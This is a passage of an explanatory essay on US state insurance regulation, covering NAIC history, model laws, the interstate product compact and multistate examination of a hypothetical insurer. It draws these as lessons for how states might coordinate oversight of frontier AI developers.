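# State Insurance Regulation and the NAIC as a Model for Coordinated State Oversight of Frontier AI

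## Why do the states regulate insurance?

Insurance is the only large branch of American finance whose main regulators are the states rather than the federal government. A company that sells policies in all fifty states and the District of Columbia answers to 51 regulators, each of which applies its own jurisdiction's law, with no general federal insurance regulator above them. The heads of these 51 agencies, usually called commissioners, coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a private non-profit body that they govern.

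State insurance regulation is relevant to people who want states to oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A few companies offer those models in every state, and state insurance commissioners have supervised national companies for a century and a half. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly recommends that states pioneer new AI policies while working towards harmonisation across jurisdictions. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* also asks states to keep aligning on a common core of rules.

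In a 2016 speech, Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, said the insurance groups it supervised had about $2 trillion in assets, or roughly a quarter of the industry's total, which implies about $8 trillion in all. By 2018 the Federal Reserve's share had fallen below a fifth. *The Role of Federal Government in Insurance Regulation*, a chapter for use with Jackson and Tahyar's textbook *Financial Regulation*, reprints part of the speech and lists other federal roles in insurance, such as running flood insurance and Medicare and setting rules for employee benefit plans. The Federal Reserve always had far fewer people working on insurance than the states did. Justin Schardin of the Bipartisan Policy Center, whom the chapter also reprints, counted about 70 at the Federal Reserve in 2015, compared with about 12,000 at the state regulators and the NAIC.

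*Insurance Regulation* (Webel 2005), a background report for the US Congress, called state regulation of insurance "largely a historical artifact". That seems right about its origin. At the decisive moments, the parties often argued about taxes or about which regulator would be more lenient, and only sometimes about which level of government would regulate better.

### What an insurance regulator does

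The buyer of an insurance policy pays first for a promise that may fall due decades later. Few buyers can judge whether the company will still have the money then, or compare the terms of two policies. Randall (1999) points out in *Insurance Regulation in the United States* that an insurer does not know what a policy has cost it until all the claims are in, so companies competing for customers can easily charge too little and fail. Regulators respond to these problems with two kinds of supervision.

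Regulators supervise solvency to check that insurers can pay claims. Insurers file quarterly and annual financial statements under statutory accounting, a set of conservative rules specific to the industry. Regulators review each insurer's reserves and investments, inspect its books from time to time, and can take over a failing insurer.

Regulators supervise market conduct to check that insurers treat their customers lawfully. They review policy wording, advertising, sales, and claims handling. In many states, car and home insurers need the regulator's approval for their prices before charging them.

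Both kinds of supervision concern the price of insurance. An insurer that charges too little may become insolvent and be unable to pay claims, while charging too much is unfair to customers. A regulator who holds premiums down to please voters may therefore cause a solvency problem later, which is one reason to keep the two tasks separate even where one agency does both.

An insurer's home state and the other states that license it share the work of regulating it. The home state, or "domiciliary state", is the one under whose law the company exists, and its commissioner leads the supervision of the company's finances. To do business in another state as an admitted insurer, the company needs a licence from that state, called a certificate of authority. For example, if an insurer organised in Ohio sells home insurance in Texas, Ohio's regulator has the main responsibility for whether the company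 is financially sound. The Texas regulator decides whether it may sell in Texas and polices how it deals with Texans.

Each state may still make its own assessment of any insurer it licenses. Webel found that the largest states, including New York and California, regulated the solvency and internal practices of every insurer doing business there, wherever it was based. Smaller states relied heavily on the NAIC's financial analysis.

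States choose their insurance commissioners in different ways and give them different titles. Randall counted eleven states that elected theirs in 1999, while governors appointed most of the rest. New York's commissioner is its superintendent of financial services, whose department will also house the state's new office for frontier AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

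### Paul v. Virginia and the founding of the NAIC

States were the first to regulate insurance because early American insurers were local. From the 1790s, state legislatures chartered insurers one at a time and wrote rules into each charter. Massachusetts began to require annual reports in 1818, and New Hampshire created the first insurance agency in 1851. According to Webel, fires did much to speed up regulation, because one large fire could bankrupt many local insurers, and legislatures responded by creating agencies to set reserve requirements and collect information about solvency. States also taxed policies from out-of-state companies at much higher rates than policies from their own companies.

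By the 1860s, insurers that worked across state lines wanted to escape state regulation. They hoped for a federal regulator, which they expected to be weaker than the more aggressive states. Congress would not create one, so they went to court.

The test case came from Virginia, where in February 1866 the legislature barred insurers incorporated elsewhere from doing business without a licence. To get one, an insurer had to deposit between $30,000 and $50,000 in bonds with the state treasurer. In May several New York fire insurers appointed Samuel Paul, a Virginia resident, as their agent. Paul offered to meet every requirement except the bonds, so the state refused him a licence. He sold a policy anyway, and a court in Petersburg fined him $50. The insurers, led by their trade body, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, then used the conviction to challenge state regulation of insurance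 as a whole.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Paul v. Virginia*, decided in November 1869 (some accounts give 1868, when the Court's term began). Justice Stephen Field's opinion considered two clauses of the Constitution. One guarantees the citizens of each state the "privileges and immunities" of citizens in the others. Field wrote that a corporation is not a citizen. It is created by the state that charters it, and other states need not recognise it. They may exclude it entirely, confine it to certain places, or demand whatever security they think best for their own people. The certificate of authority is based on the same idea, that a state sets the terms of entry. The Supreme Court later limited those terms, holding in 1985 that taxing out-of-state insurers more heavily violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

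The other clause gives Congress power over commerce "among the several States". The insurers argued that selling fire insurance from New York to Virginians was plainly such commerce. Field disagreed, reasoning that a policy is a personal contract to make good a loss, not an article shipped from one state to another and put up for sale. The policy also takes effect only when the local agent delivers it. He concluded that it was therefore a local transaction under local law.

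The Court went further than it needed to when it ruled that insurance was not commerce at all. It could have upheld Virginia's statute on the narrower ground that Congress had passed no conflicting law. The broader ruling cast doubt on whether Congress could ever regulate insurance, and for the next 75 years only the states did.

In 1871 George Miller, New York's superintendent of insurance, invited the regulators of all thirty-six states to a meeting. Nineteen states sent someone, and thirty were represented at a second meeting that year. The group, then called the National Insurance Convention, later became the NAIC. A trade paper reported that the commissioners wanted insurance laws that were "not reciprocal, but identical; not retaliatory, but uniform", and they did agree on a standard annual statement for life insurers. Some of the most respected regulators would have gone further. Elizur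 Wright of Massachusetts, whom Randall credits with the title of "Father of Insurance Regulation", thought that simplicity called for a national bureau and doubted that a state could protect itself against other states' insurers as well as the federal government could. State regulators have wanted uniform rules for as long as the state system has existed, and they formed the NAIC because there was no national authority to set those rules.

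### How the insurers changed sides

The ruling in *Paul* had disappointed insurers, but it also shielded them from federal antitrust law. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 bankrupted many fire insurers, a New York legislative committee recommended that companies set their rates together, so that competition would not leave them short of money for the next disaster. Most states came to encourage this practice, which would have been a federal crime in almost any other trade.

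Missouri's superintendent of insurance resisted the fire insurers' rate increases. The companies brought 137 lawsuits, and a court let them charge the higher rates while it held the disputed money. In the late 1930s a later superintendent, Emmett O'Malley, settled the lawsuits by giving the companies 80 per cent of that money in return for payoffs from 134 of them. Missouri's attorney general uncovered the bribery. Since the companies had worked through rate bureaus covering several states, he took the matter to the US Department of Justice.

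In late 1942 a federal grand jury indicted one of those bureaus, the South-Eastern Underwriters Association, along with its nearly 200 member companies and 27 individuals. The members held 90 per cent of the fire insurance that shareholder-owned companies sold in six southern states. According to the indictment, they fixed premiums and agents' commissions and used boycotts against companies, agents and customers who would not go along. The defendants did not deny that the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbade such conduct in trade generally, but they argued that it did not apply to them because insurance was not commerce. They relied on a Supreme Court case that the industry had lost in the 1860s, when it argued that insurance was interstate commerce.

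The insurers lost again in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association*, when the U.S. Supreme Court (1944) ruled by four votes to three that insurance sold across state lines is interstate commerce and that Congress can regulate it. Justice Hugo Black's opinion rested heavily on how the business worked. Only 18 of the member companies had their home offices in the six states, while 127 had headquarters in New York, Pennsylvania or Connecticut. Between 1931 and 1941, local agents collected $488 million in premiums, most of which went to home offices elsewhere, and $215 million came back to pay for losses. Such a business, Black wrote, "is not separated into 48 distinct territorial compartments". *Paul* and the cases that followed it had all concerned state laws rather than Acts of Congress, so the Court had never had to decide what Congress could do.

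Black did not say that the states had to stop regulating insurance. He even treated a long history of state regulation as a strong reason to uphold state law where Congress had not acted in conflict with it. But courts would have to weigh that reason case by case, and the states stood to lose taxes on premiums that brought in about $120 million a year. Some insurers immediately challenged the taxes in court, and others paid under protest.

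### The McCarran-Ferguson Act

The NAIC quickly drafted a bill, Senators Pat McCarran and Homer Ferguson introduced a version of it, and Congress followed the draft closely. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (1945) on 9 March, nine months after the ruling. When it sent Congress its draft, the NAIC argued that state officials were close to the people affected and that the states already had the statutes and trained staff. This was a fair point by then, since the states had spent three-quarters of a century under *Paul* building an apparatus that the federal government lacked.

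The McCarran-Ferguson Act opens by declaring that continued state regulation and taxation of insurance is in the public interest, and that Congress's silence should not be read as a barrier to it. This matters legally because courts sometimes strike down state rules that burden interstate commerce even when Congress has passed no law on the subject, and the declaration gives Congress's consent to state insurance rules in advance.

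The McCarran-Ferguson Act then reverses the usual relation between federal and state law. Ordinarily, a federal statute displaces any state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Under the Act, a federal statute does not "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law enacted to regulate the business of insurance unless the federal statute "specifically relates to the business of insurance". Congress can still override the states, but only by legislating about insurance.

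*Department of the Treasury v. Fabe* (1993) shows that the rule protects state regulation of insurance but not every state law that applies to insurers. An Ohio insurer had failed, and the federal government claimed more than $10.7 million from it. A general federal statute put the government first among an insolvent debtor's creditors, but Ohio's insurance law put it fifth, behind policyholders and others. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Ohio's law prevailed to the extent that it protected policyholders and paid the cost of winding up the company. It did not prevail where it put employees and general creditors ahead of the government, because those preferences had too little to do with insurance.

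Congress treated antitrust law separately, in a way that gave the states a reason to regulate. After June 1948, the federal antitrust statutes would apply to insurance "to the extent that such business is not regulated by State law", and boycotts and coercion would be illegal regardless. The NAIC drafted a model law that let insurers continue setting rates jointly under a commissioner's supervision. Within a year, 37 states had passed similar laws, and by 1951 every state regulated property and casualty rates. Few other NAIC texts have probably had this much pressure behind them. In 2021, Congress withdrew the antitrust exemption from most of health insurance.

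The rule against accidental preemption became relevant to AI in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year block on state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the block before the bill became law. Four NAIC officers noted in Route Fifty's *Stopping federal moratorium empowers states to continue robust, tailored AI oversight* (2025) that the block had not specifically targeted the business of insurance, as McCarran-Ferguson requires of a federal law that overrides state insurance law. In a letter to the Senate that June, the NAIC raised the possibility that state rules on insurers' use of AI would stay in force despite the moratorium, but warned of legal ambiguity until the question was settled. States could not have used the same argument to defend laws on the developers of AI models, because McCarran-Ferguson protects only laws that regulate the business of insurance.

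## What is the NAIC, and how do its texts become law?

The McCarran-Ferguson Act left insurance regulation to the states but did nothing to make their rules match. That job falls largely to the NAIC, which writes texts that states can turn into law and runs the databases and filing systems that their regulators share. The NAIC itself cannot license an insurer, fine one or make law. Those decisions "remain with the regulators in each jurisdiction", according to the NAIC's *Budget*, an online guide to its finances.

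### Members, staff and money

The NAIC is a Delaware non-profit corporation with 56 members, one for each state, the District of Columbia and five territories. Under its bylaws (NAIC, 2021), each member has one vote, so Wyoming's vote has the same weight as New York's. The members elect four officers each year by secret ballot. Mitchell Williams' *NAIC 2025 Fall Meeting Summary* reports that Scott White of Virginia is president for 2026. The officers, the most recent past president and three members from each of four geographical zones form a 17-member Executive Committee, which manages the organisation and hires its chief executive.

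Most policy work takes place in eight standing committees, lettered A to H, and in the task forces and working groups below them. The D Committee covers market conduct, for example, and the E Committee covers accounting, investments and financial examinations. The H Committee covers innovation, cybersecurity and technology, including AI. Major proposals go on to the plenary, a meeting of all the members.

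The NAIC has a large permanent staff for an association of 56 officials. Its 2026 budget provides for 576 positions, 278 of them in information technology. Randall wrote in 1999 that the NAIC had started out giving advice and drafting model laws, and had grown to resemble a federal agency in many ways.

The states pay for very little of this. The NAIC (2025) adopted a 2026 budget with operating revenue of $175.2 million, about 1.5 per cent of it from members' assessments. Each member pays between $10,000 and $150,000 a year. Most of the remaining revenue comes from insurers, insurance agents and buyers of data.

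| Source of income | 2026 budget | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Database filing fees | $51.6 million | Insurers file their financial statements with the NAIC instead of separately with each state |
| Licence fees and administrative services | $37.9 million | Mostly the use of NAIC records by a national registry that processes agents' licences |
| Valuation services | $36.3 million | NAIC staff assess the credit quality of insurers' investments |
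| Transaction filing fees | $25.7 million | Insurers submit prices, policy forms and tax returns electronically |
| Publications and data products | $18.0 million | Data companies and others buy or license NAIC material |
| Meetings, training and other | $3.3 million | Mostly registration for national meetings |
| Member assessments | $2.6 million | General support from the commissioners' own departments |

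Regulators can generally see an insurer's statements within 24 hours of filing. The insurer pays a database filing fee of $30 for every million dollars of premium, up to $108,817 for a single company and $544,085 for a group. The NAIC's figures imply that about 4,600 companies filed in 2025, which spreads the cost of the shared system much more widely than a fee on the handful of frontier AI developers could.

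The NAIC's expenses for 2026 are now $186.7 million after mid-year changes, and it has proposed $204.1 million for 2027. Its budget was a little over $62 million in 2007, according to *A Study on State Authority* (Schacht, Foudree and Zimmerman, 2007). Some companies that pay its fees are uneasy about this growth. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade body for mutual insurers, supported the state system but worried about the increase in the NAIC's assets and revenue, according to the NAIC's *Summary of Comments Proposed 2026 Budget*.

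Selling information also fits poorly with a public role. *At NCOIL, state lawmakers look to claw back power from NAIC*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that the NAIC restricts access to its data and meetings to fund itself. That complaint is now partly out of date because the NAIC made its last paid publications free for consumers to use directly in 2025. It still expects about $12 million from data products in 2026, and it charges most paying attendees $950 or more for a national meeting.

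### Model laws

The NAIC tightened its procedure for model laws in 2007. ThinkAdvisor's *NAIC Changes Model Law Policy* (2007) reported that drafting could begin only after the committee responsible for the subject and the Executive Committee had each approved the project by a simple majority. The subject must need a uniform national standard, and the NAIC must commit serious resources to helping states adopt the model. A working group then prepares a text and takes comments from insurers, consumer advocates and others. The finished model needs a two-thirds vote in both the responsible committee and the plenary, where two-thirds of the membership is 38 votes.

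Even then the model binds nobody. A state legislature can enact it as written, change it or ignore it, and for years legislatures often ignored NAIC models. The NAIC used to need only a simple majority of commissioners to adopt a model. Georgia's commissioner, John Oxendine, explained in PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Considering New Policy for Model Laws* (2007) that the higher threshold was meant to prevent models that only one or two states would enact. Commissioners who voted for a model would also be personally committing to it.

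A year later the commissioners found that they disagreed about what a yes vote committed them to, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Considers What a Vote Really Means* (2008). The NAIC cannot really settle this with a voting rule, because commissioners can lobby for a bill in their state but have no vote on it, and the legislature may have different priorities.

Legislators also have their own organisation, the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), which writes competing models. A state can therefore face two national models on one subject, from two bodies that both favour state regulation. In 2004 NCOIL was working on a model for market conduct examinations, and the NAIC asked for changes. Insurance Journal (2004) reported that NCOIL's executive committee accepted the heavily negotiated text by 19 votes to 9, largely so that the states could present a united front against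 Congress. Insurers disliked several of the changes but took no official position because they hoped to keep the process moving.

### Bulletins and manuals

A commissioner who does not want to wait for the legislature can issue a bulletin explaining how the department interprets existing law. PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Changes Model Law Process* (2007) describes how, under the NAIC's 2007 rules, subjects that do not qualify for a model law can become guidelines, a category that includes bulletins and statements of best practice.

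The NAIC chose this route for insurers' use of AI. JD Supra's *NAIC Report 2023 Spring National Meeting* (2023) noted that a group was drafting an "interpretative bulletin" and hoped to publish a first version by early summer. The NAIC adopted the model bulletin later that year. Bulletins are quick to issue because they rely on existing statutes, but this also limits what they can require. A bulletin would have nothing to interpret in a state with no statute on frontier AI and no official in charge of it.

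The NAIC influences the law most directly through its technical manuals. A state legislature might require by statute that insurers prepare their accounts according to the NAIC's accounting manual, including later amendments. When the NAIC amends the manual, insurers in that state must follow the new version, even though the legislature has not voted again. Lawyers call this "dynamic" incorporation by reference. In "static" incorporation, the statute adopts the edition of a particular date.

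Schwarcz argues in *Is U.S. Insurance Regulation Unconstitutional?* that dynamic references give the NAIC control over what insurers must report, how they value their assets and debts, and how they calculate the capital they need. He considers this an unconstitutional transfer of lawmaking power to a private body.

The NAIC uses this power routinely. The minutes of the NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary* (2024) record that in August the members adopted amendments to the next year's Valuation Manual, which governs the reserves that life insurers hold for future claims. In March 2026 a working group met twice about collateralized loan obligations, which are securities backed by pools of loans to companies. The group was deciding how to treat them in risk-based capital, the formula that sets how much capital an insurer must hold against its risks. Forvis Mazars' *March 2026 NAIC Related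 Activity* (2026) calls the long-running dispute a "saga". The dispute so far concerns only the formula for life insurers and fraternal societies, but the result will probably spread to the formulas for other insurers.

Some legislators think they have delegated too much authority. At an NCOIL meeting described by the R Street Institute, Robert Williams, an expert on state constitutions at Rutgers, said that public bodies may sometimes need to delegate highly technical questions to outside experts, but should not delegate policy questions. Jason Rapert, an Arkansas senator and NCOIL's vice-president at the time, suspected that many legislators did not know about the arrangement.

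Williams's distinction is sensible but hard to apply. A capital charge, for example, is a technical number, but it also affects which investments life insurers find worth buying. Schacht and colleagues, who wrote their study for NCOIL's research foundation, made a similar point about the NAIC's electronic system for filing prices and policy forms. They argued that the NAIC had spent years improving the system while few people asked whether states still needed to approve prices and forms.

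The R Street Institute suggested that legislatures vote again on these statutes in every session. That would remind members what they had delegated, but a state that let its statute lapse would no longer follow the same rules as the others. Dynamic references would probably appeal to states that want rules for frontier AI, because methods of testing models change faster than most legislatures can act. Those states would first need a body they trusted to maintain the manual.

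### The insurance product compact

States can bind themselves more firmly through an interstate compact, a contract that each legislature enacts. The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact covers life insurance, annuities, disability income insurance and long-term care insurance. Without it, an insurer must seek approval for a new product state by state. Under the Compact, the insurer can still do that, or it can file once with a joint public agency governed by the member states' commissioners. If the product meets the agency's uniform standards, the insurer can sell it in every member state that has not opted out of the relevant standard. These standards have the force of law as soon as they take effect, whereas an NAIC model law has none until a state enacts it.

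The Compact was itself an NAIC text that legislatures had to enact, so it also shows how long enactment can take. In the late 1990s, state regulators had to choose between approving products faster and risking federal preemption, according to the Insurance Compact's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Congressional Consent Position Statement*. The NAIC created the Compact in 2002, according to Hilton (2021) in *Delaware The 45th State To Join The Insurance Compact*. NCOIL and the National Conference of State Legislatures endorsed it.

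Colorado enacted the Compact in 2004. The joint agency formed in 2006, once 27 states with 40 per cent of national premiums had joined, and it accepted its first filings in June 2007. Delaware became the 45th state to join in August 2021. South Carolina has since become the first state to leave, in a disagreement over long-term care rates that Hilton describes in *North Dakota the 47th jurisdiction to join the interstate insurance compact*. North Dakota joined in 2023, and the Insurance Compact (2024) announced South Dakota's entry in February 2024.

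The Compact now includes 46 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The states outside it include California, Florida and New York, three of the four largest by premium in the NAIC's figures. Reaching this membership took 22 years, even under a federal threat and with support from legislators' own organisations. A model law without those advantages will probably do worse, unless the NAIC makes it a condition of accreditation.

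The Compact has saved its members a great deal of duplicated work. The Insurance Compact's *2025 Annual Report* counts more than 15,770 approved products since 2007, which would otherwise have required about 559,600 separate state filings. The agency lists only 19 office staff and spent $3.6 million in 2025. The 291 companies registered with it that year wrote 85 per cent of the country's premiums for the kinds of insurance the Compact covers. The agency took years to become self-supporting. It borrowed from the NAIC between 2007 and 2012, began repaying in 2020 and still owed $1.5 million at the end of 2025.

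Larger states have more influence in the Compact than in the NAIC. The six members with the most premiums have guaranteed seats on the Compact's 14-seat management committee, and the other members share the remaining eight.

### Amica v. Wertz

A dispute over one life insurance policy exposed a weakness in the Compact. In January 2014 Amica Life sold Martin Fisher a $500,000 policy that named Michael Wertz as the beneficiary. The policy excluded suicide for the first two years, as the Compact's standard allowed, but a Colorado statute let insurers exclude it for only one. Fisher died by suicide in March 2015, in the policy's second year, and Amica refused to pay.

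A federal trial court sided with Amica, concluding "to its surprise" that Colorado's legislature could let an agency make a rule that modified a statute. The federal appeals court asked the Colorado Supreme Court to decide that point of state law. In *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020), the state court agreed with Wertz. Under Colorado's constitution, only the legislature makes law. It may set a framework and leave an agency to fill in the details, but it may not authorise the agency to override a statute.

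Amica argued that the legislature had kept control because it could opt out of any standard. The court replied that the power to reject a rule afterwards did not cure an improper delegation, and that the rule would still be in force until the state opted out. It also did not matter that Colorado's commissioner sat on the joint agency and might have voted for the standard, because a commissioner who wanted a rule different from the statute had to ask the legislature for it.

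Amica also cited cases in which interstate compacts had overridden state law. The court found that Congress had approved the compacts in all of those cases, which made them federal law and therefore superior to state statutes. Congress had not approved the Insurance Compact. The justices limited their ruling to standards that conflict with Colorado statutes and were adopted under a compact without congressional approval. The Insurance Compact stresses that the ruling left the Compact's power to approve products intact.

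The decision binds only Colorado, but other states' constitutions contain similar limits on delegation. The Insurance Compact has since argued that Congress implicitly consented in 2006, when it passed a law allowing the District of Columbia to join. It did not make this argument in *Amica*. The Compact's drafters had thought consent unnecessary because McCarran-Ferguson already left insurance to the states. The 2006 law seems a weak basis for consent, since it authorised only the District to join. States that formed a compact on frontier AI would do better to ask Congress for explicit approval, at least if they wanted the compact's standards to prevail over their own statutes.

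The Compact's members have also tried to avoid further conflicts by adjusting the standards. In August 2026 they amended a standard on long-term care insurance because Colorado law prohibits charging men and women different rates. The Insurance Compact's *Compact Chronicles* (2026) reports that the amendment's exception applies only to stand-alone policies, and only where a binding court ruling or opinion requires it. Life insurers opposed the amendment as a threat to uniformity, while Colorado officials said it would help the state avoid opting out. The amendment passed with the required two-thirds vote.

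## How is a national insurer examined?

Prairie Casualty, a hypothetical insurer incorporated in Iowa, sells home and car insurance in all fifty states and collects about $600 million in premiums a year. Each state's commissioner has licensed it and could send examiners to its offices. In practice, Iowa does most of the financial supervision because it is the company's home state. Iowa's regulator analyzes the company's regular filings and examines it on site at least once every five years.

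### Filings and desk analysis

Prairie files an annual statement by 1 March and a shorter statement after each of the first three quarters. An independent accounting firm audits the annual figures, and an actuary signs an opinion on whether the company has set aside enough money for claims. Insurers of the same type use the same NAIC forms, so a regulator can compare Prairie with its competitors line by line.

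An analyst at Iowa's insurance division reads these filings. NAIC tools score the company on a set of financial ratios and flag unusual results, such as very fast growth in premiums. A flag does not prove that anything is wrong. The NAIC's *Financial Condition Examiners Handbook* (2024), the standard guide for state examiners, advises regulators not to rely on any single scoring system. The analyst also watches for new managers or owners, downgrades by rating agencies and surprises in the auditor's report.

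The division uses all of this to give Prairie a priority score, which helps it decide how soon and how closely to examine the company. It updates a supervisory plan at least once a year. The results go into an Insurer Profile Summary, a confidential file that regulators in other states can request.

The NAIC updates its handbooks every year, and states adopt them in different ways. Iowa's examination statute refers to whichever examiners' handbook is in effect when the commissioner makes a decision. A Florida rule instead adopts the 2023 edition of a companion handbook on desk analysis, although the NAIC's *Financial Analysis Handbook* (2026) is now available. Florida's regulator concluded that posting the text online would violate federal copyright law, so it directs readers to two offices in Tallahassee or to the NAIC. States that want to base frontier AI rules on an outside manual should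 first make sure they can publish it.

### The on-site examination

The Iowa Code's *Examination of Insurance Companies* chapter lets the commissioner's examiners see all of Prairie's books and computer records, issue subpoenas and question people under oath. If Prairie refuses an examination, the commissioner must immediately revoke its certificate of authority. Because Prairie is an Iowa company, the state's attorney general must then ask a court to appoint a receiver to wind it up.

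In each examination, examiners assess the company's condition as of a fixed date, usually 31 December. Under an NAIC planning checklist, they notify the company and its outside auditors at least six months before that date. The examination then proceeds in seven phases.

In the first phase, the examiners learn how Prairie works. They read the analyst's file, interview directors and senior managers, and list the company's main activities, such as setting prices, paying claims and investing. In the second, they consider what could go wrong in each activity if the company had no safeguards. The NAIC sorts these risks into nine classes: credit, legal, liquidity, market, operational, pricing and underwriting, reserving, reputation, and strategic. Examiners rate each risk by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. If they suspected that Prairie sets aside too little for storm claims, they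 would record this as a reserving risk and probably rate it high, since reserves are the largest liability of most insurers of this kind.

In the third phase, the examiners assess Prairie's safeguards. They might check whether an independent actuary reviews the reserves and whether managers follow the actuary's advice. In the fourth phase, they judge how much risk remains, which determines how much testing they do in the fifth. If the safeguards are good, a few tests may be enough. But if managers have repeatedly overruled the actuary, the examiners might pull claim files, check the underlying data and have their own actuary recalculate the reserves.

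In the sixth phase, the examiners use their findings to update Prairie's priority score and supervisory plan. In the seventh, they write an examination report, which the commissioner can publish, and a confidential management letter for observations that do not belong in the public report. Iowa should share the letter with the other states that license Prairie if they can keep it confidential.

Before 2007, examiners using the handbook mainly checked whether an insurer's accounts were right. The NAIC broadened the approach because many insolvencies had started with poor oversight by management, and a badly controlled business risk can take years to appear in the accounts. The newer method seems better suited to catching problems early, but it depends heavily on judgement. An examiner who overrates a safeguard in the third phase will skip the tests that might have exposed the mistake. The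 NAIC therefore requires the person in charge of examining a multistate insurer to be a Certified Financial Examiner or to work directly under one.

After the fieldwork, Iowa's examiners have 60 days to file their report, and Prairie then gets up to 30 days to dispute it. The commissioner then has 20 days to adopt the report, send the examiners back for more information or call a hearing. The commissioner can order Prairie to correct any violation of the law that the report reveals. Every member of Prairie's board must review the adopted report, and the minutes must record that they did. The commissioner keeps the final report confidential for 20 days, which gives Prairie time to ask a court to block publication.

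Prairie pays for all of this, including the reasonable cost of any outside lawyers, accountants and actuaries that Iowa hires. The Iowa Code requires the commissioner to pay examiners in line with industry standards and exempts them from the state's usual civil service rules. It also bars examiners from owning a financial interest in the companies they examine, with a few exceptions such as holding a policy. A similar arrangement would let states hire expensive specialists to examine frontier developers without using taxpayer money.

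Insurers have less reason to favor open-ended billing. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) complains in *Financial Analysis and Examination* that examiners often do work on site that analysts should have done at their desks, which makes the process inefficient and costly. The handbook partly addresses this because it instructs examiners to reuse the work of a company's own auditors where they can.

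### How the states share the work

The other states where Prairie does business could run their own financial examinations, but the NAIC encourages them to rely on Iowa's or take part in it. Iowa announces the examination in a shared tracking system at least 90 days before it begins, and the system emails every state where Prairie is licensed or writes business. A state that wants to join has 15 days to ask.

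The state must also give a valid regulatory reason for taking part. Valid reasons include serious concerns about Prairie's finances, documented suspicions of fraud, an unusually large number of complaints, or the state accounting for at least 10 per cent of Prairie's premiums. The NAIC explicitly says that keeping an examiner busy is not a valid reason. Iowa can also ask for help if it is short of staff. Normally no more than one state from each of the NAIC's four zones takes part. If Iowa turns a state down, that state can ask its zone's coordinator to settle the dispute.

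These limits spare Prairie dozens of separate inspections. They also leave most states dependent on the quality of Iowa's work, which those states accept largely because of the NAIC's accreditation programme.

#### Groups and lead states

Many large insurers belong to groups whose companies have different home states. Suppose Prairie's parent company also owns a life insurer in Nebraska and a small car insurer in Ohio. One of the three states becomes the lead state and coordinates supervision of the whole group. The regulators usually agree on the lead state by considering where the group has its head office, which state is home to the most companies or premiums, and which has the most experienced staff.

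If Iowa leads, it plans the group's examination and acts as the main contact for top management. It can divide a very large group into smaller sets of companies and delegate the examination of one set to another accredited state. During a coordinated examination, one team interviews the directors and tests the companies' shared systems, such as claims software. Nebraska and Ohio can then use the results.

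Examiners still have to do some work separately for each company, because Prairie may be healthy while the car insurer is running out of money, and a policyholder has a claim only against the company that issued the policy. They test each insurer's account balances against a threshold suited to that insurer and write a separate report on each one. A state also must not postpone the examination of a troubled insurer to fit the group's timetable.

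Some groups also operate abroad. Their state and foreign regulators meet in supervisory colleges to compare what they know about a group and plan their work. For example, the lead state can use a college to help choose the date for the next group examination.

#### Questioning the home state

An insurer in financial trouble gets attention from beyond its home state. According to a 2009 article published by the NAIC and written by Therese Vaughan, then its chief executive, the NAIC's own analysts monitored every "nationally significant" insurer, in addition to the states' own analysis. An insurer generally qualified if it had at least $50 million in premiums in any of the past three years and did business in five or more states. Insurers that met these criteria wrote 85 per cent of property and casualty premiums and almost 95 per cent of life and health premiums.

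If the analysts found something unusual at Prairie, they would refer it to the NAIC's Financial Analysis Working Group. This group, which had 16 experienced state regulators in 2009, would question Iowa's regulator and often invite the regulator in to discuss the company. The group could only recommend action, but Iowa's regulator would know that other states could examine Prairie themselves or take away its licences.

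Vaughan argued that this pressure offsets a home state's temptation to go easy on a struggling local company. This is plausible, since losing the right to sell in Texas or Florida could ruin a national insurer. But Vaughan was defending the system as head of the NAIC. The group also discusses companies in private, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often the pressure changes a home state's decision.

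The home state must also account for its actions later. For reviews under the NAIC's *Accreditation Program Manual*, it lists its financially troubled multistate insurers and reports whether it took steps to control each one, whether it examined each one more often than every five years, and how promptly it told the other affected states.

#### Sharing confidential files

All of this depends on regulators being able to share their files. Under the NAIC's model law on examinations, an examiner's working papers are confidential, and people suing the insurer cannot obtain them by subpoena. Accreditation also requires states to let confidential information be shared with other regulators who must protect it. A state that signs the NAIC's Master Information Sharing and Confidentiality Agreement can send files to any other signatory whose laws would protect them, without negotiating a separate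 agreement with each one.

Iowa's statute similarly lets the commissioner send examination results to the NAIC, law enforcement or insurance regulators in other states and countries, if the recipients agree in writing to keep them confidential. A recipient might be unable to keep that agreement if its open-records law required disclosure. States that wanted to exchange a frontier developer's security plans would probably need matching confidentiality statutes first.

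### Market conduct examinations

Any state where Prairie does business can also run a market conduct examination, which checks how the company treats its customers. For example, if Texans complain that Prairie is slow to pay for hail damage, the Texas regulator can examine how Prairie handles Texas claims without waiting for Iowa. The two kinds of examination can overlap, since a large enough penalty or refund could threaten an insurer's solvency.

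Without a home state in charge, a national insurer could face many separate examinations of the same practice. States therefore sometimes run a joint examination, in which a few states lead and the rest decide later whether to accept the settlement. An NAIC working group helps coordinate these examinations.

The states used this approach with UnumProvident, then the largest seller of disability insurance in the United States. Customers accused it of wrongly denying or cutting off benefits to people who were too ill to work. Maine, Massachusetts and Tennessee, the home states of its main insurance companies, led the examination. In November 2004 UnumProvident agreed to pay a $15 million fine, change how it handled claims and offer to reassess about 200,000 past decisions. It faced a further fine of up to $145 million if it failed to meet the agreed standards.

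The initial fine was small for a company of that size. The reassessment was worth more to customers, and the threat of the larger fine gave regulators some power over how the company carried it out. Most states joined the settlement, but California continued its own investigation and reached a separate agreement in October 2005, with an $8 million penalty and further changes to the company's practices. A multistate settlement binds only the states that sign it, so a large state that wants tougher terms can hold out for them.

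### Risk-based capital

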